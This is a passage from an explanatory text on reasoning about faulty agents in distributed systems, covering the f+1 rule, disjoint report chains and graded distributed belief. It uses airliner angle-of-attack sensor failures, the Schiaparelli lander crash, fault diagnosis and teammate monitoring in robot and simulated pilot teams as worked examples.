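The agents must also be distinct, because a faulty robot could send the same false report a hundred times. So the receiver needs to know who sent each message. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, ensure this by assuming direct links between processes, so that a faulty process cannot impersonate another.

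Suppose there are four robots and f = 1. Robots a, b and c each have a camera pointing at the shelf, while d is in another aisle and depends on their reports. The shelf is occupied or empty, and the faulty robot is a, b, c, d or none of them, which makes ten cases. Robot d assumes that it is not faulty, which leaves eight. A faulty robot may report anything, including the truth.

| Reports that d has received | Cases left | What d believes about the shelf |
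|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | nothing |
| a: "occupied" | 5 | nothing |
| a: "occupied"; b: "occupied" | 4 | occupied |
| a: "occupied"; b: "empty" | 2 | nothing |
| a: "occupied"; b: "empty"; c: "empty" | 1 | empty |

The report from a removes the three cases in which the shelf is empty and a is correct. The only remaining case with an empty shelf is the one where a is faulty. If b also reports "occupied", this case goes too, because both robots would have to be faulty. If b reports "empty", one of the two robots is faulty and d has to wait for c. (In the last row, d can also tell that a is the faulty one.)

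The rule does not require a majority. In a fleet of ten robots with f = 1, two reports of "occupied" are enough to establish this before the other eight robots have replied. If two more robots then report "empty", at least one robot in each pair would have to be correct, which is impossible. Robot d would have to conclude that its value of f was too low.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that enough reports will arrive, since faulty robots may stay silent. To be sure of f+1 reports, the team needs at least f+1 correct robots with a view of the shelf, and so at least 2f+1 robots with a view in total, which is three when f = 1, as in the example. Some tasks need more, such as *consensus*, in which all the correct agents have to settle on the same decision. Schlögl and Schmid note that consensus takes at least 3f+1 agents if the faulty ones are Byzantine, whereas f+1 are enough if faulty agents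 can only crash.

A designer may also want several correct witnesses, in case one of them later leaves or breaks down. If k+f different robots report a box, at least k of them are correct.

### Relayed reports

In a large warehouse, d may be out of range of some of the robots that can see the shelf, so other robots have to pass on their reports. Suppose b reports φ to c, and c reports to d that it heard this from b. Robot d then believes H_cH_bφ. If c is correct, H_bφ is true, and if b is also correct, φ is true. If either robot is faulty, d learns nothing about the shelf. Schlögl and Schmid call a sequence such as (c, b) a *hope chain*.

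Longer chains are weaker because any member can spoil them, so d needs several. With f = 1, two chains can be enough, but only if they have no member in common:

| Chains that reach d | A robot that could have falsified both | Can d conclude φ? |
|---|---|---|
| a directly; b through c | none | yes |
| a through c; b through c | c | no |
| a directly; a through c | a | no |

In the middle row, two robots seem to have seen the box, but c could have invented both reports. In the last row, a's report also arrives through c, but a is still the only robot that reports seeing the box.

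The general theorem is that d believes φ if it has more than f *disjoint* chains for φ, where disjoint means that no agent belongs to two of them. Each faulty agent can then spoil at most one chain, so f faulty agents leave at least one chain with only correct members. Starting from d, we can remove one H at a time along that chain until only φ is left.

If d already believes that certain agents are faulty, it ignores all chains that contain them and subtracts their number from f. For example, if f = 1 and d believes that a is faulty, a single report from b is enough, because d has already accounted for the one fault.

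A report might also loop through the same robot several times. Schlögl and Schmid prove that d can ignore such loops, which leaves a finite number of chains to check. So d can apply the test to its own message log in a bounded number of steps, without working out which worlds it considers possible.

The network's layout limits the number of disjoint chains. According to Rincon Galeana and Schmid, when some pairs of agents have no direct link and all links work in both directions, consensus requires a (2f+1)-connected network. In such a network, any two robots without a direct link have at least 2f+1 routes between them that share no intermediate robot. At most f of these routes pass through a faulty relay, so at least f+1 deliver the message unchanged. The receiver can then determine what the distant robot reported, but not whether the report is true.

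Holbrook and Naumov (2012), in *Fault tolerance in belief formation networks*, developed a logic for a related notion. Over a fixed network of channels, the relation they study holds between two groups, A and B, when no fault or malice in B can affect what the members of A come to believe. In the warehouse, this relation would fail for A = {d} and B = {c} if all of d's reports came through c. Holbrook and Naumov based their logic on a property of the relation that they call Shield Wall, which they found has no equivalent in earlier work on information flow in networks. They prove that the logic's axioms and rules yield exactly the principles that hold in every network. The logic concerns whole groups, whereas the test with disjoint chains concerns one agent's belief in one statement.

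### Mistaken, insincere and corrupted reports

A false report can reach d in three different ways. Let sent_jφ mean that agent j sent φ, and let got_dφ mean that d's log contains φ as a message from j. If φ is false and d has recorded it, exactly one of these formulas is true:

| Cause | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| j is mistaken | ¬φ ∧ sent_jφ ∧ B_jφ | j's camera is stuck, and j reports what it reads |
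| j is insincere | ¬φ ∧ sent_jφ ∧ ¬B_jφ | j reads "empty" and sends "occupied" |
| the message is corrupted | ¬φ ∧ got_dφ ∧ ¬sent_jφ | j sends "empty", and d records "occupied" |

(Here B is belief at the time of sending. It has to be the version under which an agent that knows it is faulty believes only what it knows. Under Kuznets's definition, such an agent believes everything, so a robot that knew it was breaking its protocol would count as believing its own lie.)

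A mistaken robot is faulty in the technical sense, because a correct robot's beliefs are true, but its report followed its protocol exactly. An insincere robot need not intend to deceive. In the framework of Kuznets and colleagues, a robot may perform one action and record another, so it could send "occupied" while logging that it sent "empty". An attacker who has taken over the robot could send the same message on purpose.

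A relay or the receiver can corrupt a message. If c changes a message it is relaying, then c is a faulty member of the chain, and disjoint chains protect d against it. But if d's own receiver turns every "empty" into "occupied", then d itself is faulty and more senders won't help. If ten honest robots reported an empty shelf, d would log ten reports of an occupied one.

The f+1 rule works the same way for mistaken and insincere senders, which makes it robust but wasteful. A robot with a stuck camera may still be able to relay messages from others, but the rule treats it as faulty in everything it does because the receiver may not know what kind of fault it has.

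### Senders that go wrong in known ways

Often the receiver does know something about how a sender can go wrong. Kuznets describes a generalisation of hope, called *creed*, that uses this information. Each sender belongs to some type S, and for each type the receiver knows a precondition, pre_S(φ), which has to be true for a sender of that type to say φ. When agent a says φ, the receiver concludes, for every type S that a might belong to:

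S_a → K_a pre_S(φ)

where S_a means that a is of type S. Hope is the special case with the types "correct" and "faulty". The precondition for a correct agent is "correct → φ", and for a faulty one it is the trivial statement ⊤.

Kuznets demonstrates creed on a puzzle by Raymond Smullyan. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. An islander a says of itself and another islander b, "At least one of us two is a knave." For a knight the precondition for saying φ is φ, and for a knave it is ¬φ. The solution takes three steps:

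1. If a were a knave, it would know that the statement was false, so neither of them would be a knave.
2. That contradicts the assumption that a is a knave, so a is a knight.
3. The statement is therefore true. One of them is a knave, and since it is not a, it must be b.

A listener who knows that a speaker always lies can infer that whatever the speaker denies is true, and so learns as much as from a speaker who always tells the truth. Byzantine agents are uninformative because nobody can predict what they will say.

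The camera in the original shelf example is predictable too, because it can only jam at "occupied". Suppose its robot always sends its reading. A robot with a stuck camera then never sends "empty", so its precondition for sending that message is a contradiction. A receiver that gets "empty" can conclude that the camera works and the shelf is empty, which leaves only w2. With hope alone, the same message left w2, w3 and w4. For "occupied", creed gives the same result as hope, since robots with a stuck camera always send that message.

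The gain depends on a correct list of types. If the camera could also jam at "empty", the receiver's conclusion might be false. Kuznets describes research on creed as still in its early stages.

### Pooling what the team knows and believes

A group can also know or believe something as a whole before its members exchange any messages. A statement is *distributed knowledge* in a group if it is true in every world that no member can rule out, that is, every world reached by an arrow that all the members share. Distributed belief is defined the same way, using the arrows for belief.

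Suppose that a second robot has a scale under the shelf, and that this scale never fails. It tells the robot whether the shelf is occupied but nothing about the camera. At w4, where the shelf is empty and the camera is stuck at "occupied", pooling has these results:

| At w4 | Camera robot | Scale robot | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds compatible with what it knows | w1, w3, w4 | w2, w4 | w4 |
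| Worlds compatible with what it believes | w1 | w2, w4 | none |

Together the robots know that the shelf is empty and that the camera is stuck, although neither knows on its own that the camera is stuck. But when they pool their beliefs, no possible world remains. Every statement is then vacuously true in all remaining worlds, so the robots have a distributed belief in every statement, including that the shelf is occupied and that it is empty.

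Distributed knowledge can never be contradictory. Knowledge is factive, so every member considers the actual world possible, and it remains possible when they pool their information. Beliefs can be false, so a member may rule out the actual world, and the members may then have no possible world in common. A single mistaken member can therefore make the distributed belief of a large team contradictory and useless.

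*Cautious* distributed belief is one way to avoid this. It pools beliefs only within subgroups whose members' beliefs are consistent and to which nobody else can be added without a contradiction. The group cautiously believes only what every one of these subgroups believes after pooling. If a third robot with a working camera joins the other two, the subgroups are the mistaken robot by itself and the two other robots together. These subgroups disagree about the shelf, so the team no longer believes a contradiction, but it has no belief about the shelf. The result would be the same if ninety-nine robots disagreed with one. The team may also lose beliefs unrelated to the dispute. If only the third robot believes that the charger is free, the team does not cautiously believe it, because the mistaken robot's subgroup has no belief about the charger.

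Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) proposed *graded* distributed belief. Each agent has a belief base, which is a list of statements with weights. In the group's belief base, each statement's weight is the sum of the weights its members give it. The *implausibility* of a state is the total weight of the statements in the group's base that are false in that state. The group believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true in every state whose implausibility is at most k. In other words, φ still follows after removing any statements with a total weight of up to k.

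Suppose robot a believes the shelf is occupied, robots b and c believe it is empty, and each belief has weight 1. A state with an empty shelf has implausibility 1, because only a's belief is false there. A state with an occupied shelf has implausibility 2, because b's and c's beliefs are both false there.

| Strength k | States with implausibility at most k | What the group believes about the shelf |
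|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | everything, so it contradicts itself |
| 1 | those with an empty shelf | empty |
| 2 | all | nothing |

The contradiction remains at strength 0 but does not spread to strength 1. Lorini and Rozplokhas use the contradiction to measure disagreement, which they define by the weight that must be removed to make the group's beliefs consistent. Here the disagreement has strength 1.

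In one example, a committee of four agrees that a project deserves funding only if its idea is innovative and its team is good. Ann thinks the idea is innovative and Bob thinks the team is good, but Cath disagrees with Ann and John disagrees with Bob. If all the weights are 1, Ann and Bob together believe that the project deserves funding, but only with strength 0, because the conclusion needs both of their opinions. Cath and John believe the opposite with strength 1, because either objection is enough. Neither Ann nor Bob could have reached their joint conclusion alone, so pooling opinions involves more than counting votes.

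If each agent's report has a weight of 1, the f+1 rule follows from this definition. When f+1 agents report φ, any state in which φ is false has an implausibility of at least f+1, so the group believes φ with strength f. If the group's beliefs contradict each other even at strength f, more than f reports must be false.

Lorini and Rozplokhas add up the weights, so they assume that the agents are independent. If two robots make the same mistake for the same reason, that mistake is counted twice.

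### When one cause breaks several sensors

The f+1 rule depends on the designer's estimate of f, and a single cause can make that estimate wrong. A well-documented example involves the sensors that measure an airliner's *angle of attack*, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. The Airbus A320 has three such sensors, each with a small vane that turns with the airflow. Its computers use the measurements to stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

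On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a check flight before its return to its owner. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the crew lost control while testing the stall protections, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of BEA's final report, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days before the flight without properly shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and froze at cruising altitude, which fixed their vanes at angles typical of level flight. BEA's findings, reproduced in Albright's case study of the accident, show that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and that the monitoring system gave the crew no warning. With both sensors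 blocked, the stall protections could not work. The pilots slowed down and waited for the protections to engage until the aircraft was close to a stall. The stall warning then sounded, which shows that sensor 3 was working.

The crew had improvised the test at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual specified 14,000, and had not called out the minimum speeds beforehand. BEA named both the improvised test and the blocked sensors in its statement of the cause.

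At Perpignan, the common cause froze both vanes at nearly the same moment, when they were measuring the same real angle, so their false readings agreed. Two sensors with unrelated faults would probably have given different readings, and comparing them could have exposed the faults.

A later incident shows that two faulty sensors that agree can lead computers to ignore a working one. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German air accident investigators, describes an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board that was climbing near Pamplona, Spain, on 5 November 2014. Sensors 1 and 2 had frozen at about 4.5 degrees. The computers compared each sensor's value with the mean of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only those two in further calculations.

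Flagging any sensor that differs from the mean by more than a threshold works against one faulty sensor but fails against two that agree. Suppose two frozen sensors give the value v and the working one gives x. The mean is (2v + x)/3, so each frozen sensor differs from it by |x − v|/3 and the working sensor by 2|x − v|/3. As x moves away from v, the working sensor therefore always crosses the threshold first.

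As the aircraft gained speed, the angle at which the stall protection engages fell below the frozen value. The computers responded as if a stall were close and pushed the nose down, until the aircraft was losing about 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3. The commander levelled off by pulling hard on the sidestick and had to keep pulling to hold the altitude. The crew saw a failure message for sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested turning off the unit that processed its data, and the crew did this first, but it changed nothing. The technicians then studied the values and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew turned off the unit for sensor 2, the protection disengaged, and the aircraft handled normally again and landed safely.

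With three sensors and f = 1, two matching readings establish the angle. At Pamplona two sensors were faulty, so the rule's premise was false. If the designer had set f = 2, the system would have required three matching readings. Because sensor 3 disagreed with the other two, the system would have left the angle undetermined, which is safer than accepting a wrong one. But a system that must deliver the right angle despite two faulty sensors needs five sensors in total, and careless washing could fill all five with water.

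A common cause can make it much more likely that sensors fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in a thousand. At least two then fail together on about three flights in a million. If a washing error also disables two sensors on one flight in ten thousand, such failures become more than thirty times as common.

The requirement of disjoint chains suggests a better way to count reports. Two reports that pass through the same relay do not confirm each other, because one fault could falsify both. The same is true of reports from two sensors that went through the same wash, or from two cameras that run the same software. A designer can treat each shared cause as a member of every chain it could falsify, and then require the chains to be disjoint.

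The aircraft at Perpignan had a source of evidence that the wash could not affect. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two figures disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but according to Albright's extracts the crew did not notice it.

Regulators and the manufacturer have since tried to deal directly with sensor faults that agree with each other. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to replace certain flight computers on the A319, A320 and A321 with a version that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. After the incident near Pamplona, Airbus issued an emergency procedure, which European regulators made mandatory a day later. If the protection pushes the nose down for no good reason, the pilots disable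 it by turning off two of the three air data units.

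## Detecting false beliefs and finding the faulty agent

The f+1 rule lets a team establish what is on a shelf without identifying the faulty robot. But someone eventually has to repair that robot, and until then it counts as one of the faults the team can tolerate. The robot is unlikely to report the problem itself, because an agent that is certain of something false cannot discover the error by examining its own beliefs.

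### Why examining one's own beliefs does not help

In KD45, an agent is certain that whatever it is certain of is true, or B(Bφ → φ). The arrows of the shelf model already showed this. It also follows from the axioms, in two cases:

1. Suppose the robot believes φ. The conditional "if I believe φ, then φ" follows from φ, because a conditional with a true second half is true. The robot believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it believes the conditional.
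2. Suppose the robot does not believe φ. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe φ. The same conditional follows from this, because its first half is now false, so the robot believes it in this case too.

The robot also cannot think that a particular one of its beliefs is mistaken. To believe "I believe that the shelf is occupied, but it isn't", it would have to believe both that the shelf is not occupied and that it believes the shelf is occupied. In KD45, an agent that believes it believes something does believe it. The robot would therefore have contradictory beliefs, which axiom D rules out.

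A robot that is certain of each of a thousand readings is also certain that all thousand are right. People often accept that some of their beliefs are wrong. An author may believe every statement in a book and still admit in the preface that the book must contain mistakes, which is possible when belief falls short of certainty. David Makinson published this puzzle in 1965 as the paradox of the preface.

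The evidence therefore has to come from outside. At w4, any evidence that rules out w1 shows the robot that its camera is stuck. In general, an agent detects its own fault when its evidence rules out every world where it is correct. If other devices can fail too, the evidence may point to several suspects:

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible value | The camera reports a box two metres behind the warehouse wall | The camera is faulty |
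| A failed prediction | The robot reaches for the box and its gripper closes on nothing | The camera or the gripper is faulty, unless someone has just taken the box |
| A disagreeing teammate | A second robot reports that the shelf is empty | At least one of the two robots is faulty |

### An impossible altitude over Mars

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars after its computer calculated an altitude below zero. The agency's inquiry reported in 2017 that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its designers had expected. The unit that measures rotation reached its maximum reading and stayed there for about a second. The software treated this maximum as the real rate of rotation and calculated that the lander had tipped by about 165 degrees and was almost upside down.

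The radar then measured the slanting distance to the ground. The software converted this to an altitude by multiplying it by about −0.97, the cosine of the estimated 165-degree tilt. The result put the lander underground when it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for only three seconds and fell the rest of the way.

A perfect reasoner that knew a descending lander cannot be underground would not have believed this estimate. The lander's software never checked the estimate against that fact. The inquiry recommended such checks, for example that the altitude is not negative and does not drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. A check like this would have detected an error but not its source, since the radar, the rotation sensor or the software could have produced a negative altitude. To recover, the lander would have had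 to keep the radar's measurement and discard its own estimate of its tilt.

### Proving a fault and proving correctness

A single impossible value proves that a sensor is faulty, but a sensor may still be faulty however many plausible values it reports. This asymmetry has been proved for Byzantine agents, which may suffer any kind of fault.

As Kuznets and colleagues point out, an agent's log may contain an action that its protocol did not allow, so the agent can sometimes know that it is itself faulty. For example, a robot might be allowed to put down a box only after reading "empty", but its log records that it put one down straight after reading "occupied".

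*The Persistence of False Memory* proves that an agent can never know whether *another* agent is faulty or correct. The proof uses the brain-in-a-vat run, in which agent i imagines its whole history while the others stand still. Agent j has no fault in one version of this run and a fault that leaves no trace in another. Agent i has the same log in both versions and in the real run, so it knows neither that j is faulty nor that j is correct.

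Belief relative to one's own correctness gives better results:

| Claim | Can agent i know it? | Can agent i believe it, relative to its own correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| i is faulty | sometimes | only when it knows it |
| i is correct | never | always, trivially |
| j is faulty | never | sometimes |
| j is correct | never | only by elimination |

A correct agent has to follow its protocol, so a single forbidden action proves that an agent is faulty. No behaviour can prove that an agent is correct, because a faulty agent may do anything, including exactly what a correct agent would do. A robot can therefore establish that an agent is correct only by elimination, using the limit f on the number of faulty agents. If f = 1 and the robot has identified the faulty agent, all the others must be correct, provided that this limit is right.

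Schlögl and Schmid describe how one agent can come to believe that another is faulty. The most direct evidence is a message that no correct agent would send, such as an account of the sender's history that contradicts an earlier one. A false report of "occupied" is not this kind of evidence, because correct robots send that message whenever they see a box.

If an agent sends a message saying that it is faulty, this also shows that it is faulty, even if it meant the message as a lie. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so it never believes that it is faulty and never sends such a message.

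Other agents may also report the fault, and the f+1 rule then applies. But each fault that the agent has already identified reduces the number of further reports it needs, so whom it believes to be faulty depends on whom it already believes to be faulty. Schlögl and Schmid avoid this circularity by building up a list in steps:

1. Put on the list every agent that has sent an impossible message or admitted a fault.
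2. Add oneself if one's own log shows an action that the protocol did not allow.
3. For each agent not on the list, look for reports of its being faulty that arrived through separate chains, none of which includes anyone on the list. If there are more such chains than f minus the length of the list, add the agent.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops growing.

Suppose that f = 2 and robot d has received an impossible message from a. Robots b and c each report directly to d that e is faulty. Since a already accounts for one of the two possible faults, b and c cannot both be faulty, so d adds e to its list of faulty robots.

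Schlögl and Schmid prove that the procedure always finishes and that a correct agent's list never has more than f names. So if a third name appeared on d's list, d could conclude that either d itself was faulty or the designer had set f too low.

In some systems, a missing message can also be evidence of a fault. If messages may take any length of time, a missing message may still be on its way. In a lock-step system, however, every correct agent sends a message to every other agent in each round, and that message arrives in the same round. *The Persistence of False Memory* proves that suitable protocols allow agents in such systems to detect one another's faults, again assuming that they are themselves correct.

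### From disagreement to a list of suspects

When two robots disagree, at least one of them is faulty, and several such disagreements together can narrow down the suspects. Raymond Reiter published a general method for this in 1987. It needs a *system description*, which specifies how each part behaves when it works, and a set of observations. Three definitions do the rest:

- A *conflict set* is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the description and the observations.
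- A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set.
- A *minimal diagnosis* is a hitting set from which nobody can remove a member without missing some conflict set.

A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict set, because otherwise it would assume that a group of parts are all working when they cannot be. If it includes one from each, the remaining parts can all be working and the observations no longer contradict the description.

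Suppose robots 1 and 2 report "occupied" and robot 3 reports "empty" for the same shelf at the same time. The description contains one rule for each robot, that if it is correct, its report matches the shelf. The search then goes as follows:

1. Robots 1 and 3 contradict each other, and so do robots 2 and 3. The minimal conflict sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.
2. At least one member of {1, 3} is faulty, so try each in turn.
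3. If robot 3 is faulty, this also accounts for {2, 3}. So {3} is a minimal diagnosis.
4. If robot 1 is faulty, {2, 3} still needs explaining. Adding robot 2 gives the minimal diagnosis {1, 2}. Adding robot 3 gives {1, 3}, which is not minimal because {3} is enough.

Reiter arranged this search as a tree, with a branch for each member of a conflict set. The search can take a long time for larger systems because finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

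The shelf is occupied if only robot 3 is faulty, and empty if only robots 1 and 2 are. If at most one robot can be faulty, only the diagnosis {3} remains, which agrees with the f+1 rule. Without this limit, choosing {3} because it involves fewer faults is only a rule of thumb, though a designer who knew the failure rates could compare the diagnoses by probability. All three robots could even be faulty, since the description does not restrict what a faulty robot reports.

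The description should include every part that could have affected a report. If the reports from robots 1 and 2 both came through a relay r, the conflict sets become {1, 3, r} and {2, 3, r}. The minimal diagnoses are then {3}, {r} and {1, 2}, so assuming at most one fault no longer settles whether robot 3 or the relay is faulty. The team could ask robot 1 to repeat its report directly. A direct "occupied" would contradict robot 3 without involving the relay, leaving {3} as the only single-fault diagnosis. A direct "empty" would suggest that the relay is faulty.

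### Whether a monitor will ever know about a fault

Reiter's method explains past observations. A satellite's designers also want to know, before launch, whether its sensors will provide enough evidence to detect a fault. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, express this as a question about knowledge. They consider a monitor that observes certain events on board and raises alarms. The monitor knows φ if φ is true in every possible execution that would have produced the same observations so far. This is S5 knowledge, with the full record of observations as the local state.

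Let β be the condition that the monitor should detect, such as "the camera is stuck". A fault is *diagnosable* if, whenever it occurs, the monitor later knows that it occurred. How much later depends on the application, and engineers from industry helped to identify three patterns:

| Delay allowed | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| any finite delay | G(β → F K O β) | Whenever β is true, the monitor eventually knows that β has been true at some time |
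| at most d steps | G(β → F^≤d K O^≤d β) | Within d steps, it knows that β was true at some point in the last d steps |
| exactly d steps | G(β → X^d K Y^d β) | After d steps, it knows that β was true exactly d steps earlier |

Here G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and O for "at some time up to now". X^d means "d steps from now" and Y^d means "d steps ago".

Diagnosability fails if there is a *critical pair*, meaning two executions that give the monitor the same observations even though the fault occurs in only one of them. The monitor must respond the same way to both, so it either raises a false alarm in one or misses the fault in the other. Better software cannot solve this problem, because the sensors do not supply the information needed to distinguish the two executions.

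Bozzano and colleagues also prove that if a monitor never raises a false alarm, then it knows the fault has occurred whenever it raises the alarm. They call a monitor *maximal* if it raises the alarm whenever it knows this. A monitor with both properties raises the alarm exactly when it knows the fault has occurred.

Few real systems guarantee that every fault will come to light. A burnt-out light bulb, for example, looks like any other until someone tries to switch it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore distinguish *system* diagnosability, which covers all executions, from *trace* diagnosability, which applies to a single one. A monitor for the shelf camera illustrates the difference. Suppose that it sees the camera's reading and also that of a scale that never fails:

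| Camera | Scale | Worlds left open | What the monitor knows about the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| "occupied" | no box | w4 | it is stuck |
| "occupied" | box | w1, w3 | nothing |
| "empty" | no box | w2 | it works |

If the camera jams and the shelf is later empty, the monitor detects the fault. If the shelf is always full from then on, it never does. The fault is therefore diagnosable in some executions but not in the system as a whole. (The last row does not contradict the theorem about Byzantine agents, because this camera can fail in only one way.)

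In Bozzano and colleagues' example, two sensors, each with its own battery, supply readings to a device. The monitor can detect only whether the two readings differ. If at most one fault can occur, the monitor can never identify which sensor has failed. If two can occur, it can at least detect when both sensors have failed, because the device then stops working.

A leak in one of the batteries is diagnosable only in some executions. In one such execution, the system switches both sensors to the second battery while the first is charged, and the first then runs down although nothing is using it. A monitor without memory would miss the leak because recognising it requires knowing that the first battery was charged earlier.

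Bozzano and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the monitor automatically:

1. Start with the set of all states that the system could be in at the beginning.
2. Add every state that it could reach from these without producing an observation.
3. For each possible observation, find all the states that the system could be in just after it. These form the next set.
4. Attach an alarm to a set if the condition is true in all its states.
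5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new set until no new ones appear.

The result is a finite machine that only has to move from one set to the next as observations arrive, which suits the limited computers on a spacecraft. Bozzano and colleagues call each set a "belief state", but it contains every state consistent with the observations, so it represents K, not B. In the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

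In practice the monitor can be much smaller. The aerospace company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the Trace Gas Orbiter, the spacecraft that carried Schiaparelli to Mars. The model had 11 components, 10 possible faults and 90 bits of variables, and the monitor had only 754 states. Most of the faults could not be diagnosed in every execution, so requiring system diagnosability would have ruled out a monitor for them. A second project added timing and studied three faults in each of two redundant inertial units, and its monitor had 2,413 states. These results show that the method can handle an industrial model, but they don't measure how often such a monitor would be wrong in flight.

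### Checking knowledge by computer and adding faults on purpose

A designer who already has a monitor, or a team of agents, can check claims about their knowledge with a program called a model checker. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, describe the algorithm behind their tool, MCMAS. To find out where an agent knows φ, it takes three steps:

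1. Find all reachable states where φ is false.
2. Find every state that the agent cannot tell apart from one of these.
3. Remove the states found in step 2 from the set of reachable states. The agent knows φ in those that are left.

For K(empty) in the shelf model, step 1 finds w1 and w3. Step 2 adds w4, which gives the same reading, so only w2 is left. The same procedure can find what an agent knows on the assumption that certain other agents work, if step 2 uses only the states from step 1 in which those agents are correct. For "occupied", step 2 then finds only w2, which leaves w1, w3 and w4, as before.

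MCMAS stores whole sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of listing the states one by one. According to Raimondi and Lomuscio, this technique had already made it possible to check purely temporal claims in systems with around 10^40 states.

A model checker can examine only the faults that the model contains, and adding them by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. In 2017, Jonathan Ezekiel and Alessio Lomuscio published a method that automates this step. It starts with a model of a correctly working system and *injects* chosen faults into it. The model checker then tests whether the system still does its job, whether it recovers and whether the agents can diagnose the fault. With two colleagues, they had earlier used fault injection and MCMAS to study Autosub6000, an unmanned submarine for deep-sea exploration, starting from its engineers' simulation model.

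### Inferring what teammates believe from what they do

Robots in a team often cannot read one another's internal signals, and a broken radio may prevent them from asking, but they can watch what their teammates do. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, developed a method for monitoring teammates this way after a failure in a battlefield simulator. Three simulated helicopter pilots were supposed to fly to a way-point, where the two attackers would land while the scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the way-point, so that attacker flew on with the scout.

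None of the pilots noticed the failure, and agents also missed dozens of similar failures that Kaminka and Tambe collected from this simulator and from simulated football. Each agent assumed that the others were following the same plan because nobody had told it otherwise. Human observers usually saw such problems quickly, for example because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

In Kaminka and Tambe's method, a pilot first works out which plan each teammate's behaviour fits. It then infers the teammate's beliefs from the plan. If the teammate is still following a plan, it presumably believes that the conditions for ending the plan are false. If it has just started a plan, it presumably believes that the conditions for starting it are true. In the example, the attacker that missed the way-point can compare these beliefs:

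| | Its own | Those of the attacker that landed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | fly the route | wait at the way-point |
| Beliefs | not at the way-point; no enemy seen; no order to halt | at the way-point; no message from the scout |

The two sets of beliefs contradict each other only about the way-point. The attacker now has a reason to doubt its own sensor and can adopt its teammate's belief or ask about it. But the contradiction alone does not show which attacker is right, because the other one might have landed too early.

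Behaviour can also be ambiguous. An attacker lands both when it is waiting at the way-point and when headquarters has ordered it to halt. The scout flies forward whether or not it has noticed the way-point. Kaminka and Tambe therefore tested two ways of choosing between interpretations, one that assumes as much agreement in the team as the behaviour allows and one that assumes as little as possible. They worked through all eight combinations of pilots noticing or missing the way-point, and in six of them the pilots disagree about the plan.

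| Monitor | Assumption | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| one attacker | most agreement | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| one attacker | least agreement | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| the scout | most agreement | 6 of 6 | 0 |

These results fit two theorems about teams whose members should all follow the same plan. If the monitor's list of interpretations always includes the true one, choosing the interpretation with the most agreement never causes a false alarm, and choosing the one with the least never misses a disagreement. No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can guarantee both. Suppose a teammate behaves the same way under plans P and Q, and the monitor is following P. The teammate following P and the teammate following Q are another critical pair, because the monitor has the same evidence in both cases. A fixed rule therefore gives the same answer in both and is wrong in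 one of them.

One attacker could use both assumptions and ask its teammates only when the assumptions give different answers, which happens in four of the eight cases. It works better if every agent monitors. The attacker missed the two cases in which only the scout's plan differed from the others', because the scout's behaviour looks the same under both plans. The scout detected both cases because the attackers should land under one plan and keep flying under the other.

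Kaminka and Tambe prove that a team can detect every disagreement about which plan it is carrying out, without false alarms, if for any two plans at least one member behaves visibly differently under them. Every agent must watch these key members and assume as much agreement as their behavior allows, and at least one agent will then detect any disagreement. A designer can check in advance whether every pair of plans has such a member, and require the agents to communicate at points where this isn't so.

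Detecting a disagreement is easier than explaining it. In a second scenario, after finding the enemy, the scout radioed the attackers to join it. When neither attacker responded, the scout correctly detected a disagreement. It then chose at random between two equally good interpretations and guessed wrongly that headquarters had ordered the attackers to halt. They were still waiting for the scout's message.

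The method also misses any false belief that the whole team shares. If all three pilots miss the way-point, they fly on together and still agree with one another, so no monitor detects a failure. A common cause, such as the same defect in all three sensors, could easily produce this result. In a preliminary count by Kaminka and Tambe, somewhat more than 30 per cent of reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationships between agents, so comparing teammates would probably leave many other failures undetected.

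After a mission, designers can use the same comparison to measure how long disagreements last. Kaminka and Tambe did this for two of their own simulated football teams. The group around the goalkeeper in the 1997 team took an average of 32.8 time steps to agree on a new plan without communication and 5.8 with it. In the 1998 team, whose players had better information about the field, the figures were 13.3 and 3.7. Better perception therefore made up for only part of the missing communication.

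### How the list of faults changes the verdict

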